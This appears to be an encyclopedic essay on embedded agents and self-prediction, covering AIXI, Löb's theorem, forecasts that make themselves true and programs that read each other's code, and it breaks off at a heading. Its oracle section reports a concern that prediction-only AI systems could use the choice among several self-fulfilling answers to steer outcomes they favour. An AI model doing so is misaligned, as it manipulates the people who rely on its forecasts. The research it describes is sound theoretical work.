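# Agents that model themselves: what formal theories show that verbal accounts leave out

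## Agents inside the world they model

In decision theory and artificial intelligence, an agent is anything that uses a model of its surroundings to choose actions. An embedded agent is part of the surroundings it models. People are embedded agents, and so is any robot or program that runs on physical hardware. Most mathematical theories of choice instead describe a dualist agent, which stands outside its environment and interacts with it only through inputs and outputs. An embedded agent's complete model of its world would have to include the agent itself and the choice it is about to make. An agent's self-model is whatever in it represents its own behaviour, and much of the theory of embedded agents concerns which self-models are possible and what an agent can do with them.

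*Logical Theories for Agent Introspection* (Bolander 2003) gives a small example of how a self-model becomes necessary. A robot keeps a list of sentences about some blocks: the black block is on the floor, the dotted block is on the black one, and the white block is on the floor. Someone adds a striped block and asks the robot to put it on top of the dotted one. The robot ought to ask where the striped block is, but to do that it needs a sentence about its own list, namely that the list contains nothing about a striped block. With that sentence added, the list describes itself as well as the blocks.

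Bolander traces the paradoxes of self-reference to this loss of separation. A robot that can form sentences about its own knowledge can form "the robot does not know this sentence". If the robot knew this sentence, it would be true, and so the robot would not know it. The robot therefore does not know the sentence, which makes it true. But a robot that can follow this argument has proved the sentence, and so knows it after all. This is the knower paradox, and it follows from assumptions that sound harmless in words, namely that nobody knows a falsehood and that a good reasoner knows what it has proved.

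### The dualist agent and its formula

The most fully specified dualist agent is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. It interacts with its environment in numbered cycles. In cycle $k$ it takes an action $a_k$, and the environment returns an observation $o_k$, such as a camera image, and a reward $r_k$, which is a number. The simplest version fits on one line, as Hutter (2012) showed in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*:

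$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,[r_k+\cdots+r_m]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1\ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. Here $q$ is a program and $U$ is a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. Given a full sequence of actions $a_1\ldots a_m$, $q$ produces a full sequence of observations and rewards, so each $q$ is one complete hypothesis about how the environment responds to whatever the agent might do. The last sum includes only the programs whose output matches the observations and rewards under consideration, including all those AIXI has already received. The length of $q$ in bits is $\ell(q)$, and the weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$ halves with every extra bit, so simple environments count for more than complicated ones.

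The square bracket holds the total reward from the present cycle $k$ to the last cycle $m$. Each $\sum$ to its left sums over what the environment might return, and each $\max$ picks the best action for that cycle. The sums and maximums alternate because the agent will see the earlier results before it makes the later choices. The $\arg\max$ at the far left returns the action itself rather than its score.

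Suppose that only the last cycle remains and that only two programs fit the history, one of 10 bits and one of 12. The shorter program has four times the weight. It gives a reward of 1 for pressing the left button and nothing for the right, while the longer one gives 3 for the right and nothing for the left. Left then scores $4 \times 1$ and right scores $1 \times 3$, so AIXI presses left. If the longer program gave 5 for the right instead, AIXI would press right. Noisy environments need no separate treatment, since Hutter counts them as mixtures of deterministic ones.

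The agent's actions are inputs to $q$, and nothing inside $q$ produces them. A program $q$ can describe a hammer falling on the computer that runs AIXI, and even describe the later actions as having no effect, but it cannot describe a hammer that changes which actions come next. About the only self-model in the formula is the chain of $\max$ operators, which amounts to assuming that AIXI will choose the best action in every cycle until $m$. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, describe the original AIXI as a Cartesian dualist, an agent whose environment cannot overwrite its policy. They repeat a common comparison with someone playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons without supposing that the game is simulating him.

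AIXI is also harder to compute than the hypotheses it considers. Those hypotheses are lower semicomputable, which means that a program can approximate their probabilities from below. AIXI's own actions are at best limit-computable, which means that a program's successive guesses can eventually settle on the right action, but there is no general way to tell when they have settled. Wyeth and Hutter note that exact AIXI may be even harder to compute. AIXI is therefore not among its own hypotheses, and a world that contains a second AIXI generally isn't either. Hutter asked whether AIXI is self-aware, in the technical sense of having and using a model of its own algorithm, but left the question open.

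*From AGI to ASI* (2026) still treats AIXI as the upper bound on machine intelligence as measured by the Legg–Hutter score. This score is an agent's expected total reward over all computable environments, with simpler environments weighted more heavily. AIXI gets the top score by definition, but the score only ranks agents that are outside every environment in the test.

### The embedded agent

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) is the standard survey of what changes when an agent is part of the world it models. It was written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that worked on the mathematical foundations of AI. Demski and Garrabrant contrast two characters. Alexei plays a video game that he can hold whole in his head. He may be unsure which game it is, but he never has to think about himself. Emmy lives in the world she is trying to improve.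 Her interactions with it are not confined to fixed channels, she is smaller than it is, she can reason about and alter herself, and she is made of the same sort of parts as everything around her.

Demski and Garrabrant use these complications to divide the subject into four problem areas, with a warning that the areas overlap:

- Decision theory asks what it means to choose the best action when the choice is one more fact about the world and only one of the actions will ever happen.
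- Embedded world-models concerns how an agent can form good beliefs about a world too large to fit inside it, and one that includes the agent.
- Robust delegation is the problem of building, or becoming, a more capable successor that still serves the original agent's goals.
- Subsystem alignment asks how an agent can keep its own parts, some of which may be searching for solutions on their own account, from working against the whole.

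*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) is a recent attempt to rebuild AIXI for agents that are part of the world they model. Its hypotheses describe whole universes, and each one specifies the agent's behaviour as well as that of its surroundings. The agent therefore has to predict its own actions along with its observations, and evidence about either is evidence about the other. If it finds itself inclined to cooperate, it has learned something about any similar agent it is dealing with. Alexei can't draw that inference, because none of his hypotheses account for his own button presses.

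### Storing a copy and storing a recipe

One obstacle to a perfect self-model is that an agent, as MIRI's *Embedded World-Models* puts it, can't fit inside its own head. Suppose the agent has $n$ bits of memory, and the world contains that memory and at least one further bit that varies independently of it. Every setting of the memory is then compatible with at least two states of the world but can accurately record at most one of them. No agent can therefore be sure of holding a complete, explicit copy of a world that contains it. A detailed copy would also have to contain a copy of the agent's memory, and therefore of the copy itself.

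The argument shows that an agent smaller than its world cannot contain an explicit copy of it, but the agent could still contain a description that determines the whole world, since a short description can determine a very large object. MIRI allows that such an agent might know the true laws of physics and the exact initial conditions. It could then work out only some of the consequences of what it knows.

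For programs, such recipes exist. The naive way to write a program that prints its own text is to put the text in quotation marks after a print command. This fails, as *Programs as Diagrams* (2022) points out, because the program is always longer than the text it quotes. What works is to store a template with a gap in it and then fill the gap with a quotation of the template. In the programming language Python, two lines are enough:

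```
s = 's = %r\nprint(s %% s)'
print(s % s)
```

The first line stores a template in which `%r` marks a gap, `\n` stands for a line break, and the doubled percent sign prints as a single one. The second line fills the gap with the quoted template and prints the result, which is the two lines above. Programmers call such a program a quine, after the philosopher W. V. Quine. It uses one string twice, as text to print and as text to quote. It never opens its own file, and no part of it contains the whole program.

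Quines are a special case of a theorem that the logician Stephen Kleene proved in 1938, the recursion theorem. Take any program $p$ that expects two inputs, the first of them the text of a program. Then there is a program $p^*$ with one input that does just what $p$ would do if someone handed it the text of $p^*$:

$$p^*(d) = p(p^*, d) \quad \text{for every input } d.$$

The theorem means that a program can include the instruction "obtain my own source code", and there will be a way to carry it out. *A Swiss Pocket Knife for Computability* (2013) gives the example of a program that prints 1 when its input is its own text and 0 otherwise. In its second form, the theorem states that for every computable way $f$ of transforming programs, some program $e$ computes the same function as $f(e)$, though their texts can differ. *A Survey on Lawvere's Fixed-Point Theorem* (2025) takes the case where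 programs are numbered and $f$ adds one. No number equals its successor, but some pair of consecutively numbered programs must compute the same function.

An embedded agent such as Emmy can therefore have its own code despite its small size. But Emmy can have her code without knowing what it will do. The obvious way to find out is to run it. If the code begins by running a complete simulation of itself, however, the simulated program does the same, and so on without end, so no level ever reaches a decision.

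### The agent that defies its forecast

No method that inspects code without simply running it can forecast the behavior of every agent. A diagonal argument proves this by constructing, for any such method, an agent that does the opposite of what that method predicts.

Take an agent with two actions, Left and Right, and let $P$ be a program that reads the code of any such agent and returns the action it will take. By the recursion theorem, someone can write an agent $D$ as follows:

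1. Obtain the source code of $D$.
2. Run $P$ on that code.
3. If $P$ returned Left, go Right. If $P$ returned Right, go Left.

If $P$ returns Left, $D$ goes Right, and if $P$ returns Right, $D$ goes Left. So $P$ either gives a wrong answer about $D$ or never gives one. Computer scientists use the same construction to show that some questions about programs are undecidable. In Keller's *The Recursion Theorem* (2010), a machine runs a supposed universal decider on itself and its input, then rejects if the decider accepts and accepts if the decider rejects.

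$D$ is a simple deterministic program, and if $P$ halts, an onlooker can predict $D$ correctly by running $P$ on it and reversing the answer. The problem requires both a forecaster that always gives a definite answer and an agent that can run that same forecaster before acting and then do the opposite of what it predicts. MIRI gives an everyday version, in which a mapmaker must draw the final route of a road still under construction while the builders read the map and build so as to falsify it. The mapmaker would not have this problem if the road were already finished.

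We can state this exactly using fixed points, which are values that a function returns unchanged. If we treat the agent's reaction as a function from forecasts to actions, an accurate forecast is a fixed point of that function. $D$'s function has none. The function of an agent that ignores forecasts and always goes Left has exactly one. The function of an obedient agent, which does whatever the forecast names, has two, because "Left" and "Right" are equally accurate. Requiring accuracy then doesn't determine which forecast to announce, and whoever picks the forecast in effect picks the action. The phrase "predict correctly" obscures both the lack of an accurate forecast in the first case and the choice between two in the last. The choice is easier to overlook because the obedient agent makes every forecast come true.

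Randomness can restore a missing fixed point. If two rock-paper-scissors players can each predict the other better than chance and both try to win, no pair of definite moves is stable, because at least one player would do better by switching. In game theory, the solution is for each player to choose every move with probability one third, which leaves no pattern to exploit. Reflective oracles, which are idealised devices that answer questions about programs that can consult the same device, use randomness in a similar way.

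### What a theory can prove about its own proofs

An agent that cannot find out what it will do by running itself might still try to prove something about what it will do. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic published in 1955, applies to such proofs. According to Patrick LaVictoire, whose explanation MIRI's *New report* (2015) reproduces, so many papers on idealised agents cite the theorem because it shows the basic kind of self-reference that arises when an algorithm treats its own output as part of the universe.

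"Provable" has a narrow meaning here. Peano Arithmetic is a standard list of axioms for the whole numbers. A proof in it is a finite list of lines, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a mechanical rule, and a sentence is provable if some such list ends with it. The definition doesn't mention truth or whether anyone is convinced. Kurt Gödel showed how to code sentences and proofs as numbers, so that "$S$ is provable" becomes an arithmetic statement that a number with a certain property exists. Logicians write this statement as $\Box S$, and it is possible to prove things about it in Peano Arithmetic, just as it is about primes.

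In 1952 the logician Leon Henkin asked what follows if a sentence is equivalent to the statement of its own provability. Martin Löb's answer, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* tells the story, was more general than the question:

> If Peano Arithmetic proves $\Box S \to S$, then it proves $S$.

The formula $\Box S \to S$ means that if Peano Arithmetic can prove $S$, then $S$ is true, which seems a modest form of self-trust. Everything that Peano Arithmetic proves about the whole numbers is true, so each such formula is true. But by Löb's theorem, Peano Arithmetic can prove the formula only if it can also prove $S$ itself. When $S$ is "0 = 1", the formula amounts to the statement that Peano Arithmetic never proves 0 = 1, in other words that it is consistent. Peano Arithmetic could therefore prove its own consistency only if it also proved 0 = 1, which is Gödel's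 second incompleteness theorem.

Löb's proof needs three facts about $\Box$. First, if Peano Arithmetic proves $A$, it also proves $\Box A$. Second, it proves $\Box(A \to B) \to (\Box A \to \Box B)$, so proofs can be chained together. Third, it proves $\Box A \to \Box\Box A$, which is the first fact formalized within Peano Arithmetic. The proof also uses the diagonal lemma, which does for sentences what the recursion theorem does for programs. By this lemma, for any property that arithmetic can express, some sentence is provably equivalent to the statement that the sentence itself has that property. Now assume that Peano Arithmetic proves $\Box S \to S$.

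1. By the diagonal lemma there is a sentence $B$ that is provably equivalent to $\Box B \to S$. In English, $B$ is "if this sentence is provable, then $S$".
2. Suppose there were a proof of $B$. It would yield a proof of $\Box B \to S$. There would also be a proof of $\Box B$, and the two together would make a proof of $S$. Peano Arithmetic can carry out this reasoning itself, so it proves $\Box B \to \Box S$.
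3. With the assumption $\Box S \to S$, it follows that Peano Arithmetic proves $\Box B \to S$.
4. But $\Box B \to S$ is equivalent to $B$. So Peano Arithmetic proves $B$, and therefore also proves $\Box B$.
5. From $\Box B$ and $\Box B \to S$ it proves $S$.

The essay *Löb's Lemma* makes the argument easier to follow by separating the steps that depend on the assumption of self-trust from those that don't. Both $\Box B \to \Box S$ and its converse hold for any $S$, true or false. The argument uses self-trust only once, to get from "$S$ is provable" to $S$, and that one use is enough to produce a proof of $S$.

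The proof uses little that is specific to arithmetic. Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, reads $\Box$ as "the agent believes" and finds that all three facts hold in the usual logics of belief: the agent believes every theorem, if it believes a conditional and its antecedent then it believes the consequent, and if it believes something then it believes that it believes it. The most common of these logics adds that the agent never believes a contradiction. This is then a theorem, so the agent believes it. The agent therefore also believes "if I believe a contradiction, the contradiction is true", because a conditional with a false antecedent is true. If the logic also contains a sentence like $B$, Löb's theorem applies, and the agent believes a contradiction.

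That last "if" matters because the usual logics of belief treat "believes" as an operator that attaches to a sentence, and such a language cannot by itself build $B$. Ahrenbach replies that people understand self-referential sentences, so a logic of human-like reasoners should contain them, and he weakens the axioms instead. The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* objects to comparing knowledge with formal provability at all, because knowledge implies truth as a matter of principle while provability obeys different laws, and it seems misguided to combine the two in one system. Which side is right about an artificial agent depends on how closely its beliefs resemble the output of a proof system. The resemblance is exact for agents that act only on what they can prove, and their difficulty in vouching for their own conclusions is called the Löbian obstacle.

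### Five claims in plain English

Each of the following everyday statements about self-knowledge and choice leaves out something that a formal theory has to specify, even though the statement seems too obvious to need a proof.

1. An agent can predict itself as it predicts anything else. Bolander observes that people generally believe they can foresee their own reactions to most situations, and rely on this when they plan. The claim leaves open whether the agent sees the forecast before it acts, and whether anything as complicated as the agent is among the hypotheses it considers.

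2. Two agents that each wait for proof of the other's cooperation never cooperate. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) studies programs of this kind, which cooperate if they find a proof, within a set length, that the other program will. It sounds like two people at a door, each insisting that the other go through first. Whether a search for proofs is a kind of waiting is another matter.

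3. An agent picks the action with the best consequences. Alexei can do this because his game assigns a result to every sequence of buttons. Emmy will take one action, and someone has to say what the consequences of the others are.

4. An agent that trusts its reasoning can trust a successor that reasons the same way. "Trust" may mean accepting each conclusion as it arrives, or being sure in advance that every conclusion will be true. "The same way" may mean the same axioms, or the same methods with a faster computer and more data.

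5. A rational agent preserves its goals. The usual argument is that an agent which wants something now expects to get less of it if its later self wants something else. This takes for granted that the agent can foresee what a change to itself would do, and that it judges the change by the goals it has beforehand.

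## The view that an agent should not predict its own choice

An agent can defy a forecast of its own choice only if it has one, and according to a long-standing view in philosophy, an agent that is still deciding what to do has no such forecast, or at least shouldn't have one. Suppose you are choosing between red and white wine. The waiter may think it 70 per cent likely that you will order the red, but on this view you have no such probability until you have decided. The view's best-known defenders are the philosophers Wolfgang Spohn, Isaac Levi and Huw Price, and Levi called it "deliberation crowds out prediction". Hájek uses the wine example to attack the view in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016).

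### Acts without probabilities

The view fits the decision theory of the statistician Leonard Savage, which distinguishes three kinds of proposition. States, such as rain, have probabilities. Consequences, such as getting wet, have utilities, which are numbers for how much the agent wants them. Acts, such as taking an umbrella, have only an expected utility, which the agent calculates from those probabilities and utilities. Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, stresses that whether a proposition is a state, a consequence or an act depends on the particular decision. My taking an umbrella is an act when I decide whether to take one and a state when you decide whether to offer me yours. AIXI uses the same division and assigns no probabilities to its own actions.

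Levi distinguishes a weak thesis from a strong one. The weak thesis is that a deliberating agent must regard each of its options as a serious possibility, meaning that nothing it fully believes rules the option out. The agent may still think it 70 per cent likely that it will choose red. The strong thesis is that the agent should assign no probability to choosing any particular option, although it may be certain that it will choose one of them. Levi calls such probabilities "a useless epiphenomenon as far as deliberation is concerned", but he does not say that they are contradictory.

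Price gives a different reason, which is that an agent has, from its own point of view, no evidence about what it will choose. In *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, Liu and Price (2019) compare asking what I will do with asking whether I believe that it is raining. I answer the second question by considering the weather, not my beliefs. In the same way, they argue, I find out what I will do by considering what to do. They limit this claim to the present choice. The philosopher Frank Ramsey made the same exception for future choices in 1929, when he allowed that people can wonder whether they will keep a resolution, provided that they treat their future self as someone separate.

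### The betting argument

Ramsey also proposed the standard way to measure a degree of belief, which is to look at the bets a person will accept. If you would pay up to 70 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains, your degree of belief in rain is 0.7. Levi's argument applies this measure to the agent's own acts. The steps below restate the argument with numbers added.

1. An agent must do $a$ or $b$. It values $a$ at 10 and $b$ at 6.
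2. Someone offers it a ticket that costs $P$ and pays 1 if the agent does $a$. It now has four options: $a$ with the ticket is worth $11 - P$, $a$ alone is worth 10, $b$ with the ticket is worth $6 - P$, and $b$ alone is worth 6.
3. At any price below 1, the best option is to buy the ticket and do $a$. The agent will therefore pay anything up to the full prize, and its fair price is 1.
4. If fair prices measure belief, the agent is certain that it will do $a$.
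5. By the weak thesis, an act that the agent is certain it won't perform is not one of its options. So $a$ is its only option.
6. The same reasoning applies to every choice. A theory of rational choice would then never rule anything out, because the options would always be just the acts the theory recommends.

Levi blocks the argument at the start by denying that the agent has a probability for $a$.

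In Spohn's version of the argument, the appeal of a bet on rain depends on its odds, but a bet on your own act is attractive if the net gain is large enough. Suppose red wine is worth 5 to you and white 4. A ticket that costs 1 and pays 3 if you order white makes white worth 6, so you buy the ticket and order white. A ticket that costs 0.1 and pays 0.3 has the same odds, but it makes white worth only 4.2, so you refuse it and order red. Your choices show how much you prefer red, but not how likely you thought you were to order it. Liu and Price write out the value of each combination of act and bet, and none of these values includes the supposed probability of the act.

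Wlodek Rabinowicz replied in *Does practical deliberation crowd out self-prediction?* (2002). He granted that bets cannot measure these probabilities, and concluded that the link between probabilities and bets is looser than it looks. In Hájek's example, he is highly confident that he will fall asleep tonight, but he would probably lie awake if he stood to win a million dollars by falling asleep. The bet changes the chance it was supposed to measure, but that is no reason to deny that he was confident before anyone offered it. This seems to me to defeat step 4 as an argument that such beliefs can't exist. Levi can accept that, because he says his argument always assumed that probabilities are for calculating expected values. The remaining dispute is whether a belief that is useless for that purpose has any other use.

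Hájek also objects to step 5. You can be certain that you will order the red and still be able to order the white. An agent can also be certain that it will choose rationally without immediately knowing which choice is rational. It may need time to work that out, and until then several options remain possible as far as it knows. An agent that saw the answer immediately would not need to deliberate, so the thesis would really be that "rationality crowds out deliberation".

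Hieronymi (2026), in *Prediction and Decision*, argues that someone can be certain what she will choose and still choose it. In her example, a woman who keeps skipping her morning walk pays neuroscientists to ensure that she decides to go at 7:30 each day. Before 7:30 she sees the weather and decides to stay on the couch, though she is still sure that they will change her mind. At 7:30 she thinks "eh, fine" and goes, so she has made the decision she predicted. According to Hieronymi, people confuse being certain of an outcome with being unable to affect it. A patient may have a 30 per cent chance of developing a genetic illness whatever she does, in which case the outcome is uncertain but she has no decision to make about it. The walk is different because it is certain only because the walker will decide to take it.

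The philosopher James Joyce, who also opposes Levi, gives these probabilities a role in deliberation. A belief such as "I will decide on $a$" tends to make itself true, so the agent can hold it without the usual sort of evidence. As $a$ comes to look better than the alternatives, the agent becomes more confident that it will decide on $a$, and once the agent is certain, it has decided. Joyce agrees with Levi that "I am likely to do this, so I should" is always bad reasoning. Liu and Price conclude that the two sides mostly disagree about words, because Joyce describes as a growing belief what Ramsey would call forming an intention. Ratoff (2024) goes further than Joyce and argues that practical reasoning is only predicting, from evidence, what one will do.

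I think they are right about the psychology, but in a formal model it matters whether the number is called a probability or the strength of an intention, because only a probability has to agree with all the agent's other probabilities.

### Whether a person can always defeat a predictor

Even if an agent can't predict its own choice, someone else might. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) connects self-prediction to prediction by others. It asks whether a free agent that never chose at random could still be unpredictable to an observer with full information about it. The philosopher Michael Scriven had argued for a strong form of the claim that it could half a century earlier.

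Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, imagines someone who wants above all to avoid being predicted. This avoider knows everything the predictor knows and can deduce what follows from it. Like the agent $D$ in the diagonal argument, the avoider works out the forecast and does the opposite. So the predictor's information either implies something false or implies nothing about the choice. Keeping the forecast secret or reversing it at the last moment doesn't help the predictor, because the avoider can still work out the final forecast. Scriven adds that it would be simple to program a computer to behave like this, and concludes that determinism does not imply predictability.

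In *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966), David Lewis and Jane Shelby Richardson point out a gap in the argument. The predictor's failure is of interest only if it had enough time and computing power to finish its prediction. The avoider must also have had enough, or it couldn't have reconstructed that prediction. But the predictor has to work out what the avoider will calculate, and the avoider has to repeat the predictor's calculation, so the amount each needs depends on how much the other has.

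Let $x$ be the number of steps the predictor can take and $y$ the number the avoider can take. Write $P(x,y)$ for "the predictor finishes" and $A(x,y)$ for "the avoider finishes". The sentence "both can have enough time to finish" may mean

$$\forall y\,\exists x\;P(x,y)\quad\text{and}\quad\forall x\,\exists y\;A(x,y),$$

that is, whatever the avoider has, some amount would be enough for the predictor, and the other way round. Or it may mean

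$$\exists x\,\exists y\;\bigl[P(x,y)\ \text{and}\ A(x,y)\bigr],$$

that is, some pair of amounts lets both of them finish against each other. Scriven needs the second statement, and only the first is plausible. Suppose that each must take at least one step more than the other in order to finish. A predictor with 1,001 steps then finishes against an avoider with 1,000, and an avoider with 1,002 finishes against that predictor. But no pair of numbers has each larger than the other. If only the predictor finishes, its forecast is correct, and if only the avoider finishes, the predictor is reduced to guessing.

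The conclusion has the same ambiguity. Lewis and Richardson accept that every predictor has some avoider that it cannot predict. Scriven wanted a single avoider that no predictor can predict:

$$\forall p\,\exists a\;\text{Defeats}(a,p)\qquad\text{as against}\qquad\exists a\,\forall p\;\text{Defeats}(a,p).$$

The two formulas differ only in the order of "for every" and "there is", just as "every number has a larger number" differs from "some number is larger than every number". The English sentence "a person can always defeat a predictor" can mean either. The diagonal argument proves only the weaker claim, because it constructs a new agent for each forecasting program. Scriven compares his result to Gödel's theorem, but in that theorem too, each system has its own unprovable sentence, and no sentence is unprovable in all of them.

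Scriven could instead give the avoider unlimited time, but Lewis and Richardson reply that the predictor could then have unlimited time too. If either finished calculating, the other could eventually finish as well, and Lewis and Richardson have found no reason to think that both can finish. So both would calculate for ever, and the avoider would never make the choice that was supposed to be unpredictable.

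### Public forecasts that come true

A subject who is told a forecast does not have to reconstruct it. Some social scientists had therefore thought that a public forecast of human behaviour could never be right, except by luck. *Reflexive Prediction*, by Grunberg and Modigliani, summarises their argument as a regress in which the forecaster allows for people's reaction to the forecast, people react to the adjusted forecast, the forecaster adjusts it again, and so on for ever.

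Two papers from 1954, *The Predictability of Social Events* by Grunberg and Modigliani (1954) and one on election polls by the economist Herbert Simon, showed that the regress does not rule out a correct public forecast. As Palacio-Vera (2023) explains in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, both treat the outcome as a function $R$ of the published forecast $p$. A correct public forecast is then a fixed point, $R(p) = p$, and one must exist if $R$ is continuous and bounded. For a single percentage, the outcome can't be below a forecast of 0% or above a forecast of 100%. Since the outcome changes continuously as the forecast rises from 0% to 100%, it must equal the forecast at some point. For several quantities at once, both papers used Brouwer's fixed-point theorem.

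Suppose that a traffic office forecasts what share of drivers will use a bridge. If it publishes nothing, 80 per cent will. Each percentage point in a published forecast keeps half a point of drivers away, so a forecast of $p$ produces the outcome $0.8 - 0.5p$. The office's private forecast of 0.8 is correct as long as it stays private, but if the office publishes it, only 0.4 of drivers cross. Publishing 0.4 brings out 0.6, publishing 0.6 brings out 0.5, and publishing 0.5 brings out 0.55. This is the regress, and each error is half the size of the one before. But the office doesn't have to go through these steps. It can solve

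$$p = 0.8 - 0.5p,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p = \frac{0.8}{1.5} \approx 0.533,$$

publish 53.3 per cent, and be right. The method works even where the regress never settles. If the outcome were $1 - p$, repeated corrections starting from 0.8 would alternate between 0.2 and 0.8 for ever, but a forecast of 0.5 would still come true.

The theorem guarantees that a correct forecast exists, but Palacio-Vera points out that to find it, the forecaster has to know the whole function $R$, including how far people believe the forecast. If the drivers took the forecast half as seriously, the outcome would be $0.8 - 0.25p$ and the correct forecast would be 0.64. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that in some otherwise well-behaved economies, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless it is based on a very narrow class of data.

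Continuity can also fail, and Scriven thought that in elections it often would. Say that a candidate has the support of 60 per cent of voters, but that a third of these supporters want only to give him some encouragement and don't want him to win. If the forecast puts him above 50 per cent, they desert him:

$$R(p) = \begin{cases} 0.6 & \text{if } p \le 0.5\\ 0.4 & \text{if } p > 0.5\end{cases}$$

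Any forecast of 0.5 or less produces 0.6, and any higher forecast produces 0.4, so no published forecast can be right. If only 5 per cent of the electorate deserted the candidate, a forecast of 0.55 would come true. As Scriven noted, the problem arises when the deserters outnumber the margin above one half. An agent with two actions and no way to randomise is always at risk of a similar jump in its response to a forecast, because it has no option between Left and Right.

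### Answering with a set of values

Some questions have several self-fulfilling answers. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, describes a founder who asks an oracle how likely her startup is to succeed. Her investors will also read the answer. If the oracle says 0.1, they become discouraged and 0.1 becomes accurate. Answers of 0.8 and 0.9 would also make themselves accurate. Her question gives no basis for choosing among these numbers, so an oracle that picks one is deciding her future on other grounds. Heitzig is concerned that AI systems built only to predict could in principle learn to use this choice to bring about outcomes they favoured.

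The proposal, published in June 2026, is to report a set of values and to fix in advance which set it must be. Let $f(C)$ be the probability of the event if the oracle announces the set $C$, and let $f(\varnothing)$ be the probability if it declines to answer. A reader may narrow the announced set down and act on any part of it, so Heitzig requires that

$$C = \{\,f(C') : C' \subseteq C\,\}.$$

In words, the set consists of exactly the results that can follow when people act on some part of it. The right-hand side never shrinks as $C$ grows, so the Knaster–Tarski theorem guarantees a smallest solution, which the oracle reports. The theorem doesn't require the reaction to be continuous.

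In the election example, suppose that the reluctant supporters desert only if every value in the announced set is above one half. If the oracle gives no answer, the candidate gets 0.6, so the set must include 0.6. Announcing $\{0.6\}$ produces 0.4, so the set must also include 0.4. Announcing $\{0.4\}$ or $\{0.4, 0.6\}$ produces 0.6 again, so no other values are needed. The oracle therefore reports $\{0.4, 0.6\}$, and the result is in that set, although neither value would have been correct as a single forecast.

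In the bridge example, if the answer has to be an interval and drivers react to the average of whatever part of it they adopt, the smallest solution is the interval from 0.4 to 0.8. That is much vaguer than 0.533, the only single number that would have come true. The interval has to reach 0.8 because a reader may ignore the answer altogether.

For the startup, Heitzig assumes a baseline of 0.4 and a particular reaction to ambiguous answers. The smallest solution then contains 0.1 but leaves out 0.8 and 0.9, because a founder who starts from 0.4 drifts towards failure. A variant that treats all the self-fulfilling values alike gives the interval from 0.1 to 0.9. Heitzig calls the choice between the two rules "a real modelling decision". The freedom to choose therefore passes from the oracle to its designer, which is an improvement if one distrusts the oracle. The designer must also decide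 which kinds of set to allow.

### What the view gains and what it gives up

These results weaken one reason for banning self-prediction. An agent that reads its own forecast before acting is like the drivers or the voters, and whether the forecast can be accurate depends on how the agent reacts to it. The view therefore has to rest on Levi's claim that such forecasts are useless and on the simplicity of a model that omits them.

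Leaving out this prediction makes the theory considerably simpler. As with AIXI, the agent's choice is only an input to the model, so the agent has no forecast to defy, there is no fixed point to find, and the agent cannot do something just because it expects to.

One objection is that the view requires an agent's beliefs to change without new evidence. Hájek imagines that in the afternoon you think it 50 per cent likely that you will have red wine tonight. When you begin to deliberate at seven, you have to give up that probability, and you assign a new one once you have decided. You need not have learned anything when you gave up the first probability, and on the usual theory of probability only evidence should change your beliefs.

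The view also makes planning harder. Hieronymi recalls a stock character of this literature, Professor Procrastinate, who predicts that he will never write a review he has good reason to write. Under the exception Ramsey allowed, he can treat his later self as someone else and turn the review down. But suppose he wants to choose a whole plan, to accept now and write next week. He can have a probability for next week's writing only if it isn't part of what he is choosing, so in choosing the whole plan he cannot take his own laziness into account. Levi accepts this consequence and denies that choosing a complete strategy at the outset is equivalent to choosing step by step.

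The ban also rules out some predictions about other people. Hájek supposes that he is choosing between holidays in Italy and Iraq and knows that his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. A probability that she will worry would also be a probability that he will go, so he can't have one. Nor can he assign a probability to the choice of a twin who he believes will choose as he does. Levi's theory still permits conditional probabilities, such as the probability that the twin will cooperate given that the agent does, and these are enough to compare the agent's own options. But an agent who has to decide whether to insure against the twin's defection while still deliberating has no probability with which to price the insurance.

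## The view that an agent can reason about itself by proof

If an agent and its twin are both programs, the agent may not need to assign a probability to what its twin will do. By the recursion theorem, a program can obtain its own code, and it may also be able to read its twin's code. What code does with a given input is a mathematical fact, so the program can search for a proof of it. On this view, an agent predicts itself by proving theorems about its own code. It needs no record of its past behaviour, and everything it proves is true if its axioms are true. Most of the support for the view comes from games between programs, where proofs produce cooperation that nearly everyone expects to fail.

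### Programs that read each other's code

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players either cooperates or defects. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* uses these payoffs, with the row player's first:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Defect | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player gets 1 more by defecting than by cooperating, whatever the other player does. Two players who move once and care only about their own payoffs therefore both defect and get 1 each, although they would get 2 each if both cooperated.

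Now suppose that each player hands in a program, which receives the other program's source code and then outputs a move. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz called a pair of programs a "program equilibrium" if neither player could do better by handing in a different one. Two copies of DefectBot, which always defects, form a program equilibrium. So do two copies of CliqueBot, which cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Two CliqueBots earn 2 each, and a player who switched to any other program would face defection and get at most 1.

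Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, object that this cooperation is brittle. Two CliqueBots written in different programming languages defect against each other, and so do two that differ only in a comment. A better program would respond to what its opponent does, not how it is written. It could run the opponent's code to find out what it does, but if both programs begin by running each other, neither finishes.

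### Why two FairBots cooperate

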